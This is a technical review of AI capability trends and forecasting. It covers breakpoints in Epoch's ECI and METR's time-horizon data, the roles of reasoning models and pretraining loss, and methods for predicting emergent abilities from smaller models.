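The researchers judged each curve by how well it predicted data it had not been fitted to. For ECI, they fitted each curve to the records up to June 2024, measured its errors on later models, then added one more record and repeated the process. Their main measure was the typical error over the following six months. A flexible curve does not score better on this test just because it fits every fluctuation in the earlier data.

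They applied the procedure to four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index they built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. They prepared each dataset in four ways, one of which filled in daily values between records so that a burst of releases would not count as faster progress. The main conclusions were the same under all four preparations.

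On three of the measures, separating reasoning from non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML.

This is better evidence than the April 2024 breakpoint because it compares more curves and tests them on later models. But the split relies on hindsight. The researchers chose it in 2026, when it was already clear that reasoning models had mattered, so a forecaster in mid-2024 could not have drawn the second line. The piecewise fit, by contrast, used only past scores to locate its breakpoint.

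Several accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures. Epoch tested the ranking by leaving out one record at a time, or a tenth of the daily values, and checking whether a different curve then predicted best. The results were close enough that Epoch declined to give a precise growth rate. It can reject constant progress with some confidence, but it can't tell a sudden change from a gradual one.

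WeirdML may be an exception because it allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and gives it no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on training for those conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The three measures on which progress accelerated all lean towards programming and mathematics. These fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

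### Why the corner comes before reasoning models

The breakpoint in Epoch's ECI falls five months before the first reasoning models appeared, and the 90% interval for its date ends 24 days before they did. If reasoning models caused the acceleration, the fitted date is too early.

Part of the answer is that Epoch's two lines had to meet, so the fit could change slope but not jump. If progress jumped in September 2024 and then continued at a faster rate, the steeper line would start above the old one. The only way to join them would be to extend the steeper line back to where they cross, which would be before September.

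Epoch AI later fitted separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models to data from September 2026, so we can estimate the size of this effect. The non-reasoning line rises by 6.4 points a year and reaches 132.6 on 12 September 2024. The reasoning line starts at 137.3 on that date and rises by 14.2 points a year. The gap is 4.7 points and the slopes differ by 7.8 points a year, so the lines cross 4.7/7.8 = 0.6 years earlier, in February 2024. A jump in September can therefore produce a corner seven months before the jump.

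One doubtful data point also contributes a little to the early corner. In Epoch's first analysis, Gemini 1.5 Pro set a record of 132.3 in May 2024. The later data separate two versions of that model, which scored 127.2 in May and 132.7 in September. Removing the May record, and restoring the one that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would then have set in June, moves the corner to mid-May, which is still four months too early.

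There may also have been a real change before September. In the later data, the best non-reasoning score rose by only 1.4 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, then by 10 points in less than eleven months, reaching 137.6 with GPT-4.5. The arrival of reasoning models can't directly explain why non-reasoning models improved faster. A commenter on the forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* suggests that developers were already using reinforcement learning on programming tasks, though their models did not yet produce long chains of reasoning. The commenter points mainly to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, which was unusually good at software engineering for its time.

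Several other changes arrived within a few months of one another. Epoch lists heavier reinforcement learning, more computation per answer, and the written reasoning itself. Even a breakpoint date accurate to the day could not separate their effects, and the fitted date is uncertain by more than a year.

Pretraining loss offers a better clue. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that this loss measures a model before reinforcement learning begins. If the gains of 2024 had come from better pretraining, the loss should have fallen. It hardly moved. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the figures that Kaplan compared, using Anthropic's version of ECI:

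| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had much better pretraining but scored lower than either reasoning model. Three successive Claude Sonnet models follow the same pattern on a smaller scale, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with nearly equal losses. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. The loss figures fit that explanation well, but we can't tell from them how much of the gain came from the training and how much from giving the models longer to think.

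### One company's break, or everyone's?

The frontier is the best score from any company, so a change at one company can change the overall trend. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), argues that this happened in 2024, when OpenAI sped up and took over the frontier. On this account, Anthropic kept its old pace until late 2025 and then had a similar break.

Epoch's September 2026 scores broadly agree:

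| Company | Models compared | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 17 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 17 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (July 2023) to Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 11 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 22 |

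These rates depend on the models chosen as endpoints, and each score is uncertain by a few points. Still, Anthropic's rate did not obviously change in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with an industry-wide break.

The later Anthropic break has become the more contentious one. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and published its findings in November 2026. Infobae reports in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) that METR found Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in computation as the cause and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but stressed that this share was very uncertain.

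Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may simply be the one that reasoning models brought to OpenAI a year earlier. Nobody attributed OpenAI's break to AI assistance, since the coding agents of 2024 were too weak to help much. The timing is a problem for this theory, because Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the date METR uses. For the theory to hold, Anthropic must have started using reinforcement learning at large scale only after that release. METR saw internal evidence that might settle the question, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check.

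The size of the break also depends on whether the fit allows a jump. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no other change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models that METR included rule this out. But a jump and a change of slope can occur together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's points and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also matched them well. This was an informal fit to a published graph, but it shows that part of a 1.9-fold acceleration could be a one-time gain from building a bigger model.

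METR also warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, using that period as the baseline would exaggerate the acceleration. The lull after GPT-4 may have similarly exaggerated the acceleration of the frontier as a whole.

### Do the two measures share an error?

ECI and time horizon both bend in 2024, which is good evidence that the bend isn't due to a fault in one index. But it is little evidence about abilities that neither of them tests. Both measures rely on self-contained tasks with answers that are easy to check, and developers work hard to improve on those tasks. If training on such tasks became more effective in 2024 while other abilities improved at the old rate, both measures would bend together.

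The forum post *How to game the METR plot* makes a more sweeping objection, that the steady rise in time horizons follows almost automatically from the S-shaped curve METR fits. In the post, overall accuracy alone was enough to estimate horizons, so they do contain less independent information than their units suggest. But the curve only converts success rates into hours. It doesn't determine how quickly those rates improve from one year to the next, so it can't by itself explain why the trend became steeper.

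A more serious problem is that performance is hard to measure at the top of the scale. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) describes METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The estimate was 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader from two months earlier, but the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, METR had little evidence for setting an upper limit. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of those months could be a statistical artefact. This doubt does not extend to 2024, when the tasks were still hard enough.

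When a Mythos model reached a horizon of about 16 hours, the psychologist Gary Marcus noted in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that it was close to trend on ECI, the broader of the two measures. He also objected that a 50% success rate is a low standard for real work. The investor and author Ramez Naam went further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where he argued that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models handling much shorter tasks in practice than the benchmarks imply. At an 80% success rate, he wrote, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could handle grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is a strong reason for caution about what a 16-hour horizon means, but it doesn't bear directly on whether benchmark progress changed pace in 2024, because that would require comparable workplace data from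 before then.

### A lasting change or a temporary climb?

A corner followed by a straight line implies that the faster pace will continue. The same scores could come from two S-shaped curves added together, one for ordinary pretraining and one for reasoning:

$$y(t)=\frac{A_1}{1+e^{-r_1(t-m_1)}}+\frac{A_2}{1+e^{-r_2(t-m_2)}}$$

Each part has a final height *A*, a steepness *r* and a midpoint *m*. When the second part begins to rise, the total bends upwards much as it would at a corner. After *m*₂, the gains from reasoning shrink, and the total levels off unless something new replaces them. An analyst who has scores only from the climb can't estimate *A*₂, just as one can't estimate a benchmark's ceiling before any model approaches it.

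Later models show no slowdown. The ECI record rose at 14.8 points a year between September 2024 and August 2025, and at 14.9 points a year from then until June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5. Progress in the last six months was as fast as in the rest of the period. If the midpoint had passed by mid-2025, progress should have slowed noticeably by 2026, so an early plateau looks wrong, though a later one remains possible.

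No model in Epoch's September data had beaten that record since June. The best score from a newer model was 161.6, from Claude Opus 5, while the trend line had reached 164.5 by mid-August. The pause is too short to mean much, since two of the earlier records were more than three months apart. The end of the year will allow a sharper test, as Epoch's trend line projects a score of 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176 for a model that sets a record then.

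### The 2026 break in pretraining loss

A much larger break came to light in November 2026, in a measure that had shown almost no change during the 2024 acceleration. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the pretraining losses of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a sample of the company's own code that was not in their training data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two lines to these data for METR, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

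The figures clearly show the steep fall, but the ratio of seven is fragile because the earlier slope is so close to zero that a small change in it would change the ratio a lot. That slope also averages two very different periods. The loss dropped from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, or roughly 0.08 in a year by Epoch's release dates, then fell by less than 0.01 over the two years to o3. The pace in 2026 is about 40 times as fast as in those two years, but only about twice as fast as between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

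The plateau may be partly an artefact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz raises the concern that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer on average, each is harder to predict, which could hide a real improvement. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. A tokenizer change in 2024 would not explain a fall that began in 2026.

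Researchers disagree more about the cause. OpenAI credits mostly long-term research and investment in computation, with automation playing a smaller part. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power that was already available. The first model to benefit arrived around March 2026, close to the fitted breakpoint. If gw is right, the steep trend reflects OpenAI catching up and should flatten once the backlog is gone, whereas a lasting increase from AI-assisted research would keep it steep. The two explanations predict nearly the same curve for 2026, so a better breakpoint fit to these data would not distinguish between them.

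In 2024, capability scores sped up while the loss stood still. In 2026 the opposite happened, and the loss broke sharply from its trend while the capability measures ECI and MCI did not. In a December 2026 research note, METR suggests that this mismatch arises because models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens in an answer, which the loss does not measure. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) stresses that this is a hypothesis, and that METR reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

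## Can a sharp rise be predicted from weaker models?

The first four models in the eight-model example scored 25%, 26%, 25% and 26% on a test where guessing gets 25%. If the developer had trained only those four, a straight line through their scores would have predicted 26.6% at 10^25 FLOP. The eighth model scored 85% at that level of compute.

Adding a breakpoint to the line doesn't help. The term max(0, *x* − *c*) is zero for every model to the left of the breakpoint *c*, so if *c* lies beyond the fourth model, changing *c* or the later slope has no effect on the squared error. A rise that starts at 10^22 FLOP, one that starts at 10^30 and no rise at all fit equally well. The analyst can exclude only some earlier breaks. For example, a rise of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute from 10^20 FLOP would have put the fourth model at about 40%.

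Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, use the term "pre-emergence regime" for the stage before any models have begun to improve on a task. Forecasting is much easier once some have. They note that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, but only on tasks where some of those smaller models had already begun to improve. According to Berti and colleagues, OpenAI did not disclose its method and acknowledged that it could not predict some abilities.

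To forecast a rise that hasn't started, researchers need information that ordinary scores don't contain.

### Counting rare successes

A model that scores zero on a small test may still succeed once in 10,000 attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measure such low success rates with a method called PassUntil. For each question, they sample answers from the model until *r* of them pass, where *r* is as small as 1 or 2, then estimate the success rate by dividing *r* by the number of attempts. They stop after about 100,000 attempts if fewer than *r* answers have passed.

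They then assume that the success rate *p* depends on the number of parameters *N* through the same formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used for exact match. Taking logarithms twice turns it into a straight line, which an analyst can fit to small models and extend:

$$p = e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}, \qquad \ln(-\ln p) = \ln c - \alpha \ln N$$

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different mixtures of text and code. They fitted the law to models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to forecast the results of a 2.4-billion-parameter model on three tests: writing short programs (HumanEval), working out dates, and naming films from emojis.

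| Test | Measured | Forecast, one line for the whole test | Forecast, one line per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji films | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The researchers emphasize the first forecast in the last column, which was off by 0.05% of the measured value. The other three forecasts in that column were off by 2.9%, 1.7% and 19%. For questions that small models almost never passed, the researchers also had to estimate the success rate from the loss on the correct answer.

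The forecasts cover only a small increase in scale. The largest model has 1.6 times as many parameters as the one before it and, because the training data grew in proportion, used about 2.6 times as much computation. It still failed at least 94% of the time on every test, so the results don't show whether the method can predict the steep part of a curve.

The estimates also run high when *r* is small. If the true success rate is one in 1,000 and sampling stops at the first success, the estimates average about 0.7%, seven times the true rate, because an occasional early success produces a very high estimate. Stopping at the second success lowers the average to about twice the true rate. The forecasts and the measurements share this bias, so they may still agree, but they aren't ordinary pass rates.

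Some abilities don't follow the law, which is a more serious difficulty. Hu and colleagues tested eight BIG-bench tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, performance improved faster and faster compared with the straight line, a pattern they call accelerated emergence. They prove that a chain of reasoning steps can't explain this if each step follows the law, because the hardest step eventually limits the whole chain. They suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for one task, and that a faster-improving one takes over as models grow. A curve with two mechanisms fitted the scores well, but they fitted it to scores they already had and didn't use it to make a forecast.

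GPT-3's three-digit addition scores bend in the same way, and no single power law fits them. The trend across models with up to 6.7 billion parameters predicts an accuracy of only about 2.7% for the largest model. More precise measurements of the small models would not have corrected this underestimate. PassUntil is also unsuitable for multiple-choice tests, because even a model that guesses soon passes.

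### Moving the rise with extra training

Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples of a particular task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that it makes scores start rising in smaller models, and Snell and colleagues used this effect to make forecasts. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on different amounts of task data. With more data, the rise began in weaker models. They extrapolated from this trend to estimate where the rise would begin for models that saw only the few examples in their prompt.

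Their horizontal axis is pretraining loss, *L*, which falls as models improve. They fit

$$y = B + A\max(0,\; E(D) - L), \qquad E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

*y* is the score, *B* is the floor and *A* is the slope of the rise. *E*(*D*) is the loss at which the rise begins after fine-tuning on *D* examples, and *k*, α and *C* determine how that loss changes with *D*. The researchers estimate *A*, *B*, *k*, α and *C* together, then set *D* to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

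They tested the method on MMLU, the GSM8K mathematics problems, CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). Without fine-tuning, the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints were close to chance on all four. Versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved on all four by the end of training, so the researchers could locate the real breaks and compare them with the forecasts. Each forecast was off by at most 0.1 nats of loss, the margin they had chosen for success.

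Repeating the forecasts without the strongest checkpoints showed how early the method worked. It succeeded with models trained with 4.3 times less computation than the first model past the break on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. The GSM8K figure is slightly optimistic, because one forecast that used stronger checkpoints narrowly failed.

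A margin of 0.1 nats can also be wide in practice. In the earlier illustration of a loss threshold, an error that large doubles the required number of parameters. Converting a loss into a model size also requires an accurate scaling law, which is laborious to get from small models. In their 2026 experiments, Lourie and colleagues could see no law when they tried four hyperparameter settings at each size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

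Snell and colleagues compared several versions of their formula on the same four benchmarks, and the version above generally did best, so its errors on a new task could be larger. They also tried a harder task, the APPS programming problems. Meta's Llama 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16% of these at the first attempt. Snell and colleagues forecast that the rise would start at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no larger Llama 2 model to check this against.

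Nobody knows why fine-tuning moves the rise. It might speed up a change inside the model, or only bring out an ability the model already has. The method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills, because fine-tuning on limited data often fails to improve a model's general abilities.

### Separating easy questions from hard ones

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for changes in performance that a flat average conceals. They tested 56 models and scored each answer by −(1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability assigned to the correct option divided by the total probability assigned to all the listed options. They then sorted the questions by the average score that models below the emergence threshold got on each one.

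Scores on the hardest questions fell as models grew and later recovered, while scores on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. These trends roughly cancelled out until scores on the easiest questions began their second rise, at about the scale where overall accuracy began to rise sharply.

One hard MMLU question shows how performance can fall before it improves. It asks which way heat *doesn't* flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models assigned an average probability of 29% to the direction in which heat does flow without external energy and only 18% to the correct answer. A model that has learned some physics but misses the "not" will do worse than one that guesses at random.

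However, the sorting may produce part of this pattern. If models of similar size share arbitrary preferences among the answer options, the average used for sorting will mostly reflect the mid-sized models. The gap between "easy" and "hard" questions would then be widest for those models and narrower for the smallest and largest, even if no model knew any of the answers. Wu and Lo did not find the pattern on three tests where scores improve steadily, which is some evidence against this explanation. Ranking the questions by how difficult people find them would avoid the problem.

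Their forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, has four steps:

1. Divide the questions into easy, medium and hard groups.
2. Using only models below the threshold, fit a fifth-degree polynomial to the easy group's scores and a parabola to the hard group's.
3. Extend both curves and average them.
4. Convert the result into accuracy with a straight line fitted to the same models.

On MMLU, the new method forecast the coming rise, while an ordinary sigmoid missed it. On a test of analogies, the sigmoid stayed flat, while the new method predicted too large a rise. Wu and Lo present these results as graphs and don't give a numerical error for each forecast.

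The test is easier than a real forecast because Wu and Lo chose each threshold by looking at the full curve, including the larger models, and so already knew where the flat part ended. When they lowered the MMLU threshold from about 3.2 × 10^22 to 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP, the usual fifth-degree fit no longer captured the trend. Higher-degree polynomials also forecast poorly. A parabola fitted to scores that fall and then level off must eventually turn upwards, so the method could predict a rise that never happens.

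The dips on hard questions depend on how much probability models give to wrong options, which Schaeffer and colleagues had identified as the obstacle to prediction. On ARC Challenge, they found that predictability declined from log probability down to accuracy. The decline followed the same order in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic they checked.

Wu and Lo found a trade-off when they used the correct option's raw probability, without dividing by the total for the listed options. The dips disappeared on an arithmetic test and a Persian test, and the trend became easier to extend, but the raw probability followed accuracy less closely. On MMLU, even this measure stayed flat and then rose sharply.

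### Predicting when induction heads form

Induction heads, the components that continue repeated sequences, allow more exact forecasts because researchers can measure them directly. Aoyama and colleagues give a model 50 random tokens twice in a row. For each token in the second copy, they measure how strongly a head attends to the token that followed it in the first. The average of these values is the prefix-matching score, which is close to one for a strong induction head.

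During training, the best head's score stays near zero, climbs abruptly and levels off. The researchers dated emergence by the first corner of a three-segment fit, as described earlier, in 35 models with between 50 million and about 7 billion parameters. They then used regression to relate that date to the training settings:

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

*U* is the number of updates before the heads emerge, *B* is the number of passages in each update and *C* is the length of a passage in tokens. Doubling the batch cuts the number of updates by 23% and doubling the passage length cuts it by 35%, while model size had no detectable effect.

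The correlation between the predicted and observed number of training tokens was 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because both numbers include the tokens per update, which was known in advance and varied from about 500 to 2 million. In a fairer test, predicting the number of updates for models left out of the fit, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation on a logarithmic scale.

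The Pythia models illustrate the formula's remaining error. They were trained on batches of 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens each, so the formula predicts that induction heads form after about 400 updates, or 0.84 billion tokens. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* reports no induction heads at the 1.07-billion-token checkpoint and strong ones at 2.1 billion. The heads therefore took at least 25% more tokens to form than predicted, even though Pythia models were among the 35 used to fit the formula.

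Whether the heads form depends on the training text. No heads formed with passages of 16 tokens or fewer. Aoyama's team also trained 60 small models on artificial text, varying how often a token reappeared and how often it was then followed by the same token as before. Both affected the heads, but the second mattered more than twice as much. In another experiment, with nine artificial languages, heads never formed when each token was independent of the one before it, even with heavy repetition.

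The formula works before training starts, but the researchers could fit it only because they had already seen induction heads form in other models. It therefore can't predict an ability that no model has shown.

It also predicts the same timing for every run with the same settings, although the timing varies by chance. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* studies this problem in 30 small models that differed only in their random seeds. They learned to copy repeated sequences between steps 5,650 and 7,400. In each run, a simpler attention head that attends to the previous token formed first, and copying followed a median of 975 steps later. An alarm based on that head predicted the start of copying to within a 300-step window in all 15 runs held back for testing. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs just as well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

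With its settings fixed in advance, the alarm then succeeded in all 10 runs of a wider model and 9 of 10 runs in a new artificial language. It gave no false alarms in runs designed so that copying could never develop, but it went off in all 10 such runs in a language where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons. Requiring early signs of copying as well removed these false alarms.

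Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the 975-step delay. But across 80 runs with different settings, the alarm came about 84% of the way to emergence, so a proportional rule may carry over better than a fixed delay. All of these runs used small models learning a skill with a known precursor, and for most abilities nobody knows which component to watch.

### What score can a given budget buy?

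Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate the benchmark scores a developer could reach with a given amount of pretraining computation. They collected scores for thousands of open models, many of which had further training after pretraining. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a sigmoid that should lie above 98% of the scores at any level of computation. At 10^24 FLOP, the fitted curves give attainable scores of 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

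They fitted the curves to models from one period and checked them on models from the next period, which was usually three months long. On four benchmarks, the share of new models under the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. But a curve set far above every score would cover all the models and also miss the target by only 2 points. On a second measure, which accounts for how far the scores lie from the curve, the sigmoid's error on later models was about 21% lower than that of a flat line that ignored computation.

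In mathematics, newer models beat the curve fitted to older models more often than expected, and the attainable score at a given level of computation kept rising. A forecast based on the old curve would have underestimated the newer models' scores.

Zhang's team checked the curves only at amounts of compute that both periods covered, so the forecasts extend to later models but not to larger amounts of compute. Like a corner, a sigmoid also can't locate a rise when every known model scores at the floor.

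### How far ahead do the methods work?

| Method | Demonstrated reach | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | 1.9 to 4.3 times the computation | Training examples for the task and access to the model's weights |
| PassUntil (Hu and colleagues) | About 2.6 times the computation | Guessing almost never succeeds |
| Difficulty groups (Wu and Lo) | Beyond a threshold chosen by hand | Multiple-choice questions |
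| Training settings (Aoyama and colleagues) | Before training starts | The same change has appeared in other models |
| Precursor head (*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*) | About the last 15% of the time before emergence | A known precursor |
| Attainable scores (Zhang and colleagues) | The next period, at familiar levels of computation | Many comparable models |

The fine-tuning method might have predicted the start of GPT-3's rise in addition skill from a model trained with about a quarter of the computation. The fitted break is at about 10 billion parameters, 3.7 times the size of the 2.7-billion-parameter model, which got fewer than one sum in a hundred right. If both sizes trained on the same amount of text, the larger would also have used 3.7 times the computation, which is within the method's fourfold range. But the method aims to predict only where a rise begins, so OpenAI could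 not have used it to predict 80% accuracy at 175 billion parameters.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports differences between seeds, so a forecast for a typical model may also be wrong for a particular one. The error ranges in the fine-tuning and PassUntil tests don't include this variation, because those tests followed one training run at each size.

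None of these tests predicted a sharp rise in a current frontier model. Snell and colleagues checked their forecasts on models with up to 13 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues used models with up to 2.4 billion. Frontier models also improve through reinforcement learning after pretraining, so a forecast based on pretraining loss alone would have given nearly the same result for GPT-4o and the much more capable o3.
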